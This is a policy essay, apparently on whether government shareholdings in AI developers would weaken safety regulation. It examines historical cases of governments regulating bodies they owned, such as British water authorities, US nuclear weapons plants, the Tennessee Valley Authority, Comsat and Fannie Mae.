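Most of the four obstacles would be weaker for an AI company in which the government had a small stake. OpenAI, for example, would still be a private corporation, so a regulator with the legal authority could fine it and a court could hear the dispute. But OpenAI could use the race with China as an excuse, and it might find allies among the officials who managed the public's shares.

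### Pollution and drinking water

Almost 40 years after Wilson and Rachal's essay, *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities on a large scale. It used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act, from 2010 to 2013. Public and private owners run all three kinds of facility and must follow the same rules. The comparison accounted for differences such as a facility's size or source of water, the incomes of people living nearby, and the state and year.

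| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious breach of clean air rules | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
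| Fine after a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Public facilities broke the rules more often, but the evidence that regulators were softer on them is weaker, because only the difference in fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the other differences still matter because their data cover nearly every regulated facility rather than a sample. Those differences do describe what happened in those years, but they don't show that ownership was the cause. When they included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

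An earlier study of American water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008), concluded that public and private systems differed little in how well they followed the rules, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's results do include several differences between the two, and broadly match their own results once they account for the studies' different methods.

The conflict of interest over share values probably explains little of this pattern. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public water utilities, while federal and state agencies enforced the rules. The regulators therefore mostly had no financial interest in the facilities they spared. Konisky and Teodoro give political reasons instead. A city may have to ask voters for higher charges to replace an old water plant, whereas a private company can usually pass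 on the cost more easily. A regulator can't realistically close a town's only water supply, and a fine would fall on the same public that the regulator serves. Regulators may also see public utility managers as fellow public servants.

Regulators can be weak even when none of these reasons applies, so keeping a company private does not guarantee that anyone will enforce the rules against it. *Profiting from Pollution*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examines hundreds of emissions violations over several decades and concludes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency does not effectively limit emissions or punish the companies responsible.

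China provides a closer test, because local governments there have often owned factories and also controlled the officials who collected their pollution charges. *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (2003), by Hua Wang and colleagues, examines how far factories could bargain these charges down. State-owned factories had more bargaining power than private ones. But factories in financial trouble also had more, and those whose pollution drew public complaints had less, so ownership was only one of several factors that influenced officials.

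### State-owned telephone companies

Europe's telephone companies offer better evidence on the financial conflict, because national governments set up the regulators and also owned between 0% and 100% of the companies. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, studied the European Union's 15 member countries from 1997 to 2003, when the governments' average stake was 41%.

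They looked at the price that a new telephone company paid to connect a call to a customer of the old monopoly. A high price helped the old company and hurt the new one, and a change of a few per cent could decide whether the new company made a profit. Under European law, the price was supposed to reflect costs, but regulators had a lot of freedom to decide which costs to count. Prices bore little relation to population density, which largely determines what a network costs to run.

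Edwards and Waverman also scored each regulator's independence from 0 to 12, with one point for each safeguard, such as fixed terms of office or money from industry fees instead of the government's budget. They found that state ownership went with higher prices, but that safeguards reduced the effect. Their preferred estimate can be written as a formula:

extra price = *s* × (2.618 − 0.344 × *I*)

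Here *s* is the fraction of the company that the state owned and *I* is the regulator's score. The extra price is in euro cents per minute, compared with a fully private company under the same regulator. With an average regulator, scoring about 6.5, full state ownership added 0.38 cents to a price that averaged 1.07 cents. One more safeguard would have removed nearly all of the difference. A simpler version of the analysis gave an extra price of 0.46 cents, which about two more safeguards would have removed.

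| State's stake | Extra price with the weakest regulator (1.5 points) | Extra price with an average regulator (6.5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 cents | 0.02 cents |
| 50% | 1.05 cents | 0.19 cents |
| 100% | 2.10 cents | 0.38 cents |

These results help answer whether shares matter more than tax. Governments taxed both the new companies and the old ones, so tax gave them little reason to care which made the profit. Owning shares in the old company gave them a reason to prefer that it did, and prices were higher where the state owned more of it. Governments that planned to sell their shares had a particularly strong motive to keep the company valuable. Michael Beesley, who advised on opening up the British market, reportedly called privatisation "the enemy of liberalization".

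The estimates are less certain than the formula suggests. Edwards and Waverman had 101 observations, but many of them repeat the same country with little change from the year before. When they used only the 28 observations from 1997 and 2003, the effects were similar in size but much less certain. They also tried to correct for other factors that might have affected both the regulator's independence and the price, but they built the correction from the independence scores themselves, so it may not have removed the problem. Above 7.6 points, the formula also implies that state ownership lowers the price, which is hard to believe.

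Other research on European telecoms is mixed. An earlier study by Johannes Bauer, which Edwards and Waverman describe, also linked state ownership to higher connection prices, but it covered only one year and found no sign that an independent regulator reduced the effect. Comms Business' *Telecoms watchdogs lack powers to fight monopolies* reports that a 2007 comparison of 19 countries, commissioned by a trade association for the old monopolies' competitors, linked state ownership to less effective regulation. *Regulation and state ownership*, a paper on European telecoms from 2000 to 2004, notes that research on companies with both public and private owners has found advantages as well as disadvantages.

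### How much would a small stake in an AI company matter?

The studies of polluters provide little evidence about the effect of a 5% stake in OpenAI. They compare private facilities with government-owned ones, and most of the reasons for leniency toward the public ones depend on full public ownership. OpenAI would not have to ask voters for money to improve its safety testing, and private shareholders would bear 95% of any fine. The findings would be more relevant to the 50% stakes in the Sanders bill.

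The telecoms study comes closer, because it measures a government's financial interest in a company that also has private shareholders. If the study's formula applied to AI, which nobody has tested, a 5% stake would have a small effect under an average regulator. But the formula assumes that each extra percentage point of ownership has the same effect, and the data include almost no stakes of about 5% to test that assumption. Italy had the only one in both 1998 and 2003, at 5% and then 3.5%. By 2003 its connection price was below the average, but its regulator had the highest independence score in both years, so the Italian case can't show what a small stake does when the regulator is weak.

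The United States would have a weak regulator by this standard. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, the president can dismiss at will. Lutnick's department decided when Anthropic could offer its models again in June, and according to scenarica he also took part in early talks about OpenAI's offer of shares. He could therefore have to weigh the value of the public's stake against the danger of releasing a model.

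European telephone companies also had competitors who paid the inflated prices and so had a strong reason to complain. Anthropic would have a similar reason if the government delayed its models but not OpenAI's. If the government owned part of every leading developer and became more lenient with all of them, none of them would have a reason to object. The people at risk would have one, but under the present system they can't see the classified test results, and they would have nothing like a published price to compare.

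## What happened when governments policed industries they ran themselves?

A government that runs an industry itself has every power the substitution argument relies on. It appoints the managers, can read all the records and has no private shareholders to outvote. Statistical studies suggest that public owners break pollution rules somewhat more often than private ones. Unlike these averages, the histories of British sewage works, American nuclear weapons plants and the Tennessee Valley Authority can explain why officials went without an outside regulator and why they later accepted one.

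### Britain's regional water authorities

In April 1974 ten regional water authorities took charge of rivers, water supply and sewage in England and Wales. They absorbed about 1,400 local sewage authorities and also became responsible for preventing river pollution. An authority could now prosecute a paper mill for polluting a river that also received discharge from the authority's own sewage works. A law textbook from Oxford University Press calls 1974 to 1989 the most notable period in which the same bodies ran the sewers and were responsible for preventing water pollution.

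The planners combined the two jobs so that a single body could manage each river basin, since what one town puts into a river affects what the next town can take out. Small councils had also neglected sewage treatment for years. A working party suggested in 1970 that more than 3,000 treatment works were discharging substandard effluent, and the planners hoped that larger bodies with more technical staff would do better. They did not argue that public owners need no policing, but the merger abolished the separate river authorities that had policed the councils' sewage works.

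The new authorities largely set the limits for their own works. The Control of Pollution Act 1974 was meant to open discharge records to the public and let anyone bring a prosecution, but ministers worried about the cost and did not bring those parts fully into force until the mid-1980s. Local councils had nominated more than half of the members of the authorities' boards. A 1983 law replaced these large boards with small ones that ministers appointed and that could meet in private, so the public lost most of its means of monitoring authorities it still owned.

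By the mid-1980s, about one sewage works in five was breaching its limits, and a government survey found that river quality had declined since 1980. The authorities prosecuted farmers and factories, but no other public body had the job of prosecuting the authorities.

Lack of money was at least as big a problem as the conflict of interest. The Treasury limited how much the authorities could borrow, because their debts counted as government debt, so the authorities cut investment in sewage works. A separate regulator would have faced the same limits, but it could still have published the breaches and taken the worst offenders to court, which would have made the limits harder for ministers to defend.

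### Why privatisation forced the split

In February 1986 Margaret Thatcher's government proposed to sell the water authorities along with their powers to control pollution. Manufacturers objected to having a private company set the limits on what they could discharge. The Council for the Protection of Rural England, a conservation charity, obtained legal advice that European Community law required a public authority to enforce its water directives. Ministers postponed the sale. After the 1987 election they announced that a new public body, the National Rivers Authority, would take over policing rivers. It began work in September 1989, shortly before the government sold shares in the ten water companies.

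The authorities had had this conflict of interest since they were created. People tolerated it for 12 years in a public body but found it unacceptable in a company that would pay dividends. Trust in public ownership had much the same effect as the substitution argument, without anyone having to make that argument.

The new regulator soon used its powers. In 1990 it secured a £1 million fine against Shell for an oil spill in the River Mersey. It also pursued Yorkshire Water to the House of Lords over a chemical that had passed through a sewage works into the River Spen, but the Lords decided that the company had a defence because someone else had put the chemical into the sewer. By the mid-1990s fewer than one in ten sewage works were breaching their limits. The proportion of English rivers with good chemical quality rose from 55% in 1990 to 79% in 2008.

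The National Rivers Authority was not the only reason rivers became cleaner. The government wrote off about £5 billion of the industry's debt before the sale, and the companies could then borrow without Treasury limits and charge customers more. European law required better sewage treatment during the same years. Ministers had also relaxed the discharge limits for many failing sewage works before the sale, so some began to comply without discharging anything cleaner.

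### The private companies' record

Private owners have since broken the same rules on a large scale. In 2021 a court fined Southern Water £90 million for thousands of illegal sewage discharges between 2010 and 2015. In May 2025 the industry's economic regulator, Ofwat, fined Thames Water £122.7 million, mostly for mishandling sewage. Companies in England discharged sewage from storm overflows for about 3.6 million hours in 2024, and their serious pollution incidents rose from 47 in 2023 to 75 in 2024.

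Regulators had meanwhile let some self-policing return. From about 2010 the Environment Agency, which had replaced the National Rivers Authority, let water companies take and test their own samples from sewage works. Ofwat later found that Southern Water had manipulated its sampling to hide breaches. The government also cut the agency's budget for environmental protection by more than half during the 2010s. The agency still completed more than 60 prosecutions of water companies between 2015 and 2025, which brought over £150 million in fines. But in December 2024 the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog that checks whether public bodies obey environmental law, found that the environment ministry, the agency and Ofwat had all failed in their duties on storm overflows.

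Scotland kept its sewage works in public ownership and had separate bodies regulate them. Councils ran the works from 1975 to 1996, while river purification boards policed pollution. Today a publicly owned company, Scottish Water, answers to an environmental regulator and a price regulator. Scotland's record is hard to compare with England's, because Scotland has far fewer people per river and for years monitored few of its storm overflows.

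### One commission, two safety systems

The US Atomic Energy Commission is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because for 20 years it oversaw safety at both private nuclear power stations and its own weapons plants. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. It owned the weapons plants, hired companies such as DuPont to run them, and set and enforced the safety rules. *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009) explains that this continued wartime practice, as the army had built the bomb with no outside oversight.

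When Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, it required those companies to have licences but exempted the government's weapons plants. Offenhauer describes licensing as a way to keep public control over private activity. Federal plants, she writes, "bore a different relationship to the public interest", and Congress did not consider whether to regulate them. This is effectively the substitution argument, that the public needed a regulator to control private reactors but not the ones it already owned.

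At first the difference hardly mattered, because the commission judged both kinds of plant case by case and had few written standards. Then licensing began to change the private industry. The commission needed rules it could defend in public if it was going to refuse a licence, and it needed more staff to write and apply them. Citizens could demand hearings and go to court. By the early 1970s the two systems had become very different.

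| | Private power reactors | Government weapons plants |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A licence, which the commission could suspend | No licence |
| Safety rules | Binding regulations, open to public comment in draft | Internal orders, which the commission wrote into its contracts |
| Public hearings | Part of the licensing process | None |
| Barrier against a major leak | Containment buildings | Mostly filters and distance from towns |
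| Threat behind the rules | Loss of the licence | Loss of the contract |

The threat to cancel a contract was weak because the commission depended on its contractors to produce weapons. According to Offenhauer, the contractors tended to treat the safety orders as goals to meet over time.

The commission received advice on safety but had no duty to follow it or even answer it. In 1948 its own advisers warned that continuing to dispose of contaminated waste in the same ways for decades would create "the gravest of problems". In the late 1950s its reactor safety committee called containment "essential" for a new reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, but the commission built the reactor without it. A 1966 report calling for major safety reforms stayed secret for 21 years.

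Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but only because of its conflict of interest over private power stations. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose committee handled the bill, said it was hard to tell "where the commission ends and the industry begins". A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing private reactors. The weapons plants went to another new agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. Each agency both ran the plants and regulated their safety, so the conflict of interest remained there.

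### What happened at the weapons plants

The gap widened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed inspectors at every plant it licensed and demanded better training. At the weapons plants, an internal review in 1981 found only "isolated corrective measures". Presidents Jimmy Carter and then Ronald Reagan were pressing the Energy Department to make more warheads, and the plants put off maintenance and upgrades. Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina ran at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could have handled in an accident.

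The department also denied that environmental laws applied to it. Documents released in 1983 showed that its Y-12 plant in Tennessee had discharged 2.4 million pounds of mercury. When environmental groups sued, the department argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted it from state regulation of hazardous waste. A federal judge rejected this argument in 1984. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states gained some authority over the department's waste, but the department kept control of nuclear safety.

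Senator John Glenn of Ohio then investigated a uranium plant at Fernald, in his state. His hearings revealed that more than 230 tons of radioactive material had leaked into the Greater Miami River valley over three decades. Ohio's attorney general testified that the department had spread about 50,000 gallons of radioactive and solvent-contaminated oil on the ground at another Ohio plant and ploughed it in.

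On 6 June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. The Energy Department owned the plant and supervised the work of its contractor, Rockwell. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten offences and paid a fine of $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged nobody at the department.

Ohio also tried to fine the department over Fernald. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not fine the federal government for past violations of the main water and waste laws, because Congress had not clearly consented. Six months later, Congress changed the waste law to allow such fines.

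### A safety board that could only advise

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Congress debated who should oversee the weapons plants. One House bill would have given the job to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not want it because it had no experience of weapons production and preferred to keep civilian and military uses of nuclear power separate. Another bill would have created an administrator who could shut down a dangerous plant. Supporters of strong powers did not want a "toothless tiger", and they could point to 40 years of ignored advice.

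The Energy Department accepted that it needed an outside board but wanted one that could only advise. Its under secretary, Joseph Salgado, argued that if the board published its advice, public scrutiny would force the energy secretary to take it seriously. The Senate Armed Services Committee feared that a stronger board might insist on expensive repairs to old plants or invite lawsuits from opponents of nuclear weapons. Some policymakers warned that strict regulation would amount to "unilateral disarmament". In these debates the case against a regulator rested mainly on national security, but opponents of a strong board also defended the department itself. They argued that it had become more responsive to advisory panels and that its record on accidents and injuries was not bad, or even "excellent", though they admitted the environmental damage was enormous.

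The law Reagan signed in September 1988 created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president appoints its five members. The board can inspect plants, summon witnesses and send formal recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but can reject them. It cannot fine anyone, close a plant or delay construction of a new one.

The board worked better than its critics expected. Over its first 20 years, successive secretaries accepted every formal recommendation, according to Offenhauer, who wrote her history under an agreement with the board. Carrying out the recommendations was harder than accepting them, but the department could no longer simply ignore advice as its predecessors had. The board itself argued, in a report to Congress, that lawmakers had been right not to make it a regulator, because delays from outside regulation could harm national security.

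The board's weakness became clear when the Energy Department stopped cooperating. The 1988 law requires the department to give the board "ready access" to plants, staff and information. But in the summer of 2026 the board's chair told Congress that the department had refused it unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026). *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), on the campaigning site nuclear-news, reported that the board could also no longer issue formal recommendations, because presidents of both parties had left seats empty and only one member remained. The board's mission statement, on its web page *Our Mission and History*, still describes the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants.

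Taxpayers are still paying for the waste. *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026), a summary by congressional auditors at the GAO, reports that the department estimates the remaining clean-up will cost more than half a trillion dollars, or roughly $1,500 for every American. The estimated cost of the most expensive continuing work, such as treating soil, has risen by about $75 billion since 2022. A strict regulator could have stopped the plants from pouring so much waste into soil and rivers, where it is far harder to remove. Some of the cost was unavoidable, because making plutonium produces dangerous waste however carefully a plant handles it.

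### The Tennessee Valley Authority sets its own prices

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation created in 1933, supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven states. Private electricity companies in the United States normally need a state commission's approval to raise prices. But TVA's own board sets its prices, and federal courts have generally declined to review them. The usual argument for exempting public utilities from this approval is that commissions exist to stop monopolies from overcharging customers to enrich shareholders, and public utilities have no private shareholders.

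President Franklin Roosevelt, who proposed TVA, presented public power as a way to strengthen the regulation of private companies, not as a reason to do without it. In a 1932 campaign speech he promised that federal power projects would be "forever a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public". If TVA could sell electricity cheaply, a state commission would have evidence that a private company was charging too much.

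A utility without private shareholders can still waste its customers' money. TVA planned 17 nuclear reactors, then cancelled eight of them between 1982 and 1984 after spending billions of dollars. Private companies cancelled reactors too, but state commissions sometimes refused to let them charge customers for bad investments, so shareholders took part of the loss. TVA's customers had to repay what it had spent, because it had no shareholders and no state commission could block the charges.

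TVA's reactors needed licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, just as private plants did, although no outside agency regulated TVA's prices. In 1985 TVA shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety problems that the commission had been pressing it to fix. So the federal government was able to regulate a business it owned when Congress had given an independent agency clear power to do so.

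### Hancock v. Train and the missing permits

In the early 1970s Kentucky required anyone who polluted the air to hold a state permit. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to obey state pollution rules, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, the army and the Atomic Energy Commission refused to apply for permits. They offered to supply all the information on the application form without applying, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

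Kentucky needed the permits to enforce its rules. A permit turns a general limit on smoke into specific duties for one plant, with a deadline and regular reports, and a state can refuse or withdraw it. Without permits, Kentucky would know how much a TVA power station polluted but would have no simple way to make it stop.

Alabama had the same dispute with TVA, and the appeals court sided with the state in *State of Alabama v. Seeber*, an opinion by Judge Godbold. The appeals court in Kentucky's case sided with the federal agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the disagreement in June 1976 in *Hancock v. Train*. It held that federal facilities had to obey the state's pollution limits but did not need its permits, because Congress had not clearly said that they did. The Court wrote that nobody doubted any longer that federal plants must comply, and that the question was "how their compliance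 is to be enforced" (text from FindLaw).

A year earlier, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, had called enforcement of environmental standards at federal facilities "inconsistent and inadequate" in *Procedures to Ensure Compliance by Federal Facilities with Environmental Quality Standards* (1975).

Congress overruled the Supreme Court in August 1977 by amending the Clean Air Act to require federal facilities to obtain state permits. The president could exempt a facility only when the country's paramount interest required it. At about the same time, states, health groups and environmental groups sued TVA over its sulphur pollution. TVA's management had resisted installing expensive sulphur-removal equipment and preferred taller chimneys, which spread the pollution over a wider area. Then President Carter appointed S. David Freeman,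 who favoured cleaner power, to TVA's board, and TVA agreed to a settlement that would cost about $1 billion.

The president changed TVA's policy by appointing Freeman to its board. This is good evidence that an owner can change policy that way, which is what supporters of public stakes in AI companies hope for. But the government had tolerated the pollution for years, and TVA settled only after outsiders sued it.

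### The EPA's order that nobody had to obey

In November 1999 the federal government accused several electricity companies of rebuilding old coal plants without adding the pollution controls that the Clean Air Act required. The Justice Department sued the private companies. It did not sue the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which the federal government owns, because by tradition the executive branch does not sue itself. Instead, the EPA sent TVA an administrative order to obtain permits and install the controls.

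TVA contested the order. The EPA's appeals board upheld most of it in 2000, but in June 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that TVA could ignore the order. The Clean Air Act allowed severe penalties for disobeying such an order, and the court held that imposing them before the EPA had proved a violation in court would be unconstitutional. TVA won without a court deciding whether it had broken the law.

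This ruling also protected private companies from similar orders, so it did not favour TVA for being publicly owned. TVA did have an advantage, because the government had used only the weaker procedure against it. Environmental groups later brought their own cases, and in 2011 TVA settled with the EPA, four states and several groups. It agreed to close 18 coal-burning units, spend $3 billion to $5 billion on pollution controls and pay a $10 million penalty. American Electric Power, one of the private companies the Justice Department sued in 1999, settled in 2007, but other private companies fought for longer than TVA did, so public ownership did not clearly delay TVA's settlement.

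### The Kingston ash spill

On 22 December 2008 a dyke collapsed at TVA's Kingston power station in Tennessee and released 5.4 million cubic yards of wet coal ash, which covered about 300 acres of land and water. TVA had found leaks in the dyke in 2003 and 2006. Its inspector general, a watchdog inside the corporation, concluded that managers had failed to act on warnings and had treated ash as unimportant waste. The clean-up cost about $1.2 billion, and TVA's customers paid most of it. Tennessee fined TVA $11.5 million.

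Weak rules, more than public ownership, explain why nobody prevented the Kingston spill. The EPA had no national standards for storing coal ash until 2015, so private companies could store it just as carelessly. In 2014, about 39,000 tons of ash spilled into the Dan River in North Carolina from a site owned by Duke Energy, a private company. Duke pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $102 million. Kingston is still a problem for the substitution argument, because the federal government fully controlled TVA and had all the power an owner needs to fix the dyke.

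### Secrecy, budgets and the standards of the time

All these public bodies accepted advice and information-sharing more readily than outside enforcement. TVA offered Kentucky its data but would not apply for a permit. The Energy Department welcomed a safety board once the board had no power to give it orders. Britain's water authorities ran sewage works under limits that no outside body was responsible for enforcing. American AI developers today also have voluntary reviews and no federal permit, although the government owns none of them.

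Pressure for change also came mostly from outside these bodies. European law and a rural charity helped to split up the British authorities, and citizens' lawsuits ended the Energy Department's sole authority over its own waste. Congress acted on the safety of American weapons plants only after a disaster in the Soviet Union.

Secrecy is the most obvious rival explanation for the damage at the weapons plants. Residents could not object to leaks they did not know about, and officials put producing warheads ahead of almost everything else. But the US Navy's reactor programme was just as secret and military, and the same government owned and regulated it. Under Admiral Hyman Rickover, the programme insisted on rigorous testing, training and written standards, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used it as a model after Three Mile Island. The navy may have had a stronger motive to be careful,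 since its crews slept a few yards from the reactors. The programme's success suggests that a public owner can police itself if its managers care enough about safety, but it doesn't show how to guarantee that they will.

Secrecy explains little about the water authorities or TVA. The weapons plants put off repairs even while they received more money during the arms race, so tight budgets explain little about them. The standards of the period matter in every case, since private factories also dumped toxic waste into rivers and soil in the 1950s. These cases are also well known because they went badly, and historians write less about publicly run industries that obeyed the rules.

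Regulators did find it legally harder to act against the government than against a company, which none of these explanations covers. States could not require federal plants to get permits until 1977 or fine them for breaking hazardous-waste law until 1992, and the Justice Department would not take TVA to court. A 5% government stake would not give an AI developer this protection, but a national AI laboratory like the one Schneier and Sanders propose might well have it, unless Congress removed it in the law that created the laboratory.

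## What happened when governments owned part of a company or sat on its board?

Regulators can sue or fine a company that a government only partly owns. If the stake weakens regulation, it does so by changing what officials and lawmakers choose to do.

One of the oldest American examples is the Second Bank of the United States, founded in 1816, in which the government's stake was close in size to some now under discussion. The federal government owned 20% of the bank and the president appointed five of its 25 directors, as Froomkin explains in *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (1995). In 1833 some of these directors told President Andrew Jackson that the bank was spending money on politics and keeping them off an important committee. They could not change the bank's conduct from the inside, but Jackson used their report in his campaign against it.

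### Government directors at the Union Pacific

Congress chartered the Union Pacific in 1862 to build the eastern part of the first railway across the United States, and supported it with land and loans. The government owned no shares, but the president appointed two directors and, from 1864, five of the 20. These directors sat on the company's committees, inspected the line and reported to the secretary of the interior.

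The government's directors on the Union Pacific railway's board did not prevent one of the nineteenth century's best-known corporate scandals. The men who controlled the railway hired their own construction company, Crédit Mobilier, to build it at inflated prices. The press accused one of them, Congressman Oakes Ames, of bribing other members of Congress with Crédit Mobilier shares to get their help for the railway. The House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* examined the charge in 1873. James Brooks, a congressman who was also one of the government's directors, had obtained shares in his son-in-law's name. The House censured both men.

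The Supreme Court later held that the government's directors had "the same powers as the other directors and no more". Froomkin thinks they must also have had some duty to the public, since there would otherwise have been no point in appointing them. But no law specified what they should do if that duty conflicted with their duty to the company.

Congress added rules even though the Union Pacific had government directors on its board. In 1878 it made the company set aside a quarter of its net earnings to repay the government, and created an office to examine railway accounts. In 1887 it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railways. Before then, no federal agency regulated any railway's prices, so having government directors can't be the reason the Union Pacific went without such regulation for its first 25 years.

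### Comsat: three directors and a powerful regulator

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that would own and run the American part of a global satellite system. The government owned no shares, but the president appointed three of the 15 directors. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and other shareholders elected the remaining six.

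Some senators had wanted the government to own the satellites. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) lists "an end to reliance on ineffective regulation" among the advantages of that plan. This is a plain version of the substitution argument. It reflected doubts about the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which many people thought was weak at controlling prices. But it was an argument for complete public ownership, which Congress rejected.

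The three presidential directors were a compromise. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that he suggested them when the bill was stuck in the Senate, and that the idea probably did as much as anything to break the deadlock. The seats therefore helped win support for private ownership from people who distrusted it, and were a substitute for public ownership more than for regulation.

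Congress hoped to regulate Comsat partly through the make-up of its board. Levin describes this solution as "not commission regulation pure and simple", but a set of internal checks meant to produce some of the effects of competition. For example, AT&T owned 29% of the shares but could elect no more than three directors. Congress also gave the FCC power over Comsat's prices, ground stations, satellite design and equipment purchases. Levin calls these controls more comprehensive than those on ordinary telephone companies.

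The presidents mostly appointed prominent private citizens. In 1975 the directors included the president of the AFL-CIO, the national federation of trade unions, and a former chairman of General Motors (White House, 1975). They could bring an outside view, but they were not officials acting on an agency's instructions. Herman Schwartz, who studied Comsat's government-appointed directors in the Harvard Law Review in 1965, doubted that they would do much to protect the public. Levin suggested, more hopefully, that the FCC might look harder at any decision the government's directors had opposed.

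The FCC continued to regulate Comsat despite their presence. When Comsat wanted to enter the domestic satellite business in the early 1970s, the FCC made it use a separate subsidiary, so that its international monopoly could not subsidise the new venture. Nobody could be an officer of both companies, so Comsat's assistant secretary had to give up his post as secretary of the subsidiary, as he recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984). David Acheson, who became general counsel in 1967, complained in another interview for the project that the FCC tried to involve itself in everything the company did.

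### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks, which gives the banks money to lend again. Congress created both, but private shareholders owned them until the financial crisis of 2008. Each had 18 board seats, and the president could fill five of them, according to Inman (2007). Investors assumed that the government would rescue either company, so they lent to both at low interest rates and didn't watch closely what the companies did with the money.

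Freddie Mac provides the clearest case of a board seat delaying regulation. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) became its regulator in 1989, according to Weicher. Froomkin writes that the housing secretary also sat on Freddie Mac's board for about a year, and that HUD issued no rules for the company because it feared that doing so would be inappropriate while he held both positions. HUD held back because of this conflict of interest and did not claim that having a director made rules unnecessary, though the effect was the same while the conflict lasted. The seat may not have been the only reason for the delay, since a year is a short time for a department to write rules under new powers.

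The government was lax with Fannie Mae too. In 1991, GAO auditors found that it did not closely supervise the risks either company took or the capital each held to absorb losses. In *Federal Supervision of Safety and Soundness of Government-Sponsored Enterprises*, Stanton (1991) noted that the government usually appointed some of such companies' directors, but still called effective regulation "essential".

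Fannie Mae gave the directors whom the U.S. president appointed a special stock plan to "reinforce the mutuality of interest" between them and the shareholders. Froomkin suggests that this may have led them to put the shareholders before the public. He also cites evidence that private directors at more than one federally chartered company excluded the president's appointees from important decisions.

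Fannie Mae lobbied Congress by talking about mortgages instead of its government directors. When the Reagan administration considered cutting the company's ties to the government, Fannie Mae's chairman reportedly told congressmen that if they agreed, they would have to seek re-election after having "made it more expensive to buy a home". An AI fund that sent every voter a yearly payment could give AI companies a similar argument against regulation.

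Congress strengthened regulation in 1992 by creating the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the finances of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while HUD kept most other powers. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that its accounts were wrong, and OFHEO asked Congress for more authority. An accounting scandal at Fannie Mae followed. Presidential appointees had sat on Fannie Mae's board for years. OFHEO's 2006 report criticised the board for being poorly informed and failing to act independently of the chairman, Franklin Raines.

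President George W. Bush's administration responded by asking for a stronger regulator and no longer filling the seats, which Inman reported were all vacant in May 2007. In 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with a more powerful regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and abolished the president's right to appoint directors. Bush had therefore left the seats empty before the stronger regulator existed. If they had been a substitute for regulation, the government would have had a reason to keep them until regulation worked.

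The reform came too late. In September 2008 FHFA took control of both companies, partly because they had too little capital, and the Treasury received warrants for 79.9% of each company's ordinary shares. Since then their regulator has also controlled their management. In March 2025, according to The Real Deal's *Trump-appointed FHFA director overhauls Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac boards* (2025), FHFA's new director, Bill Pulte, removed 14 board members and made himself chairman of both boards, which he also supervises as regulator.

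### General Motors and the ignition switch

The US Treasury received 61% of General Motors (GM) in July 2009, after lending it money to survive the financial crisis. In March, the White House had already used the government's power as a lender to dismiss the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and had indicated that it would help replace most of the directors, according to an article from Stanford Law School. The Treasury later said it would stay out of daily business and vote only on major questions.

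GM was then selling small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM's compensation fund later linked the fault to 124 deaths. The dates only partly fit the idea that the government spared GM because it owned the company.

| Date | What happened | Treasury's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | GM engineers consider a fix and reject it | None |
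| November 2007 | The federal road safety agency declines to investigate why airbags are failing | None |
| July 2009 | The Treasury receives its shares | 61% |
| 2010 | The agency looks at the airbags again and takes no action | 61%, falling to about 33% in November |
| Spring 2012 | Some GM staff know that the switch can disable the airbags | About 32% |
| December 2013 | The Treasury sells its last shares | None |
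| February 2014 | GM begins its recall | None |
| May 2014 | GM agrees to pay a $35 million penalty, then the legal maximum | None |

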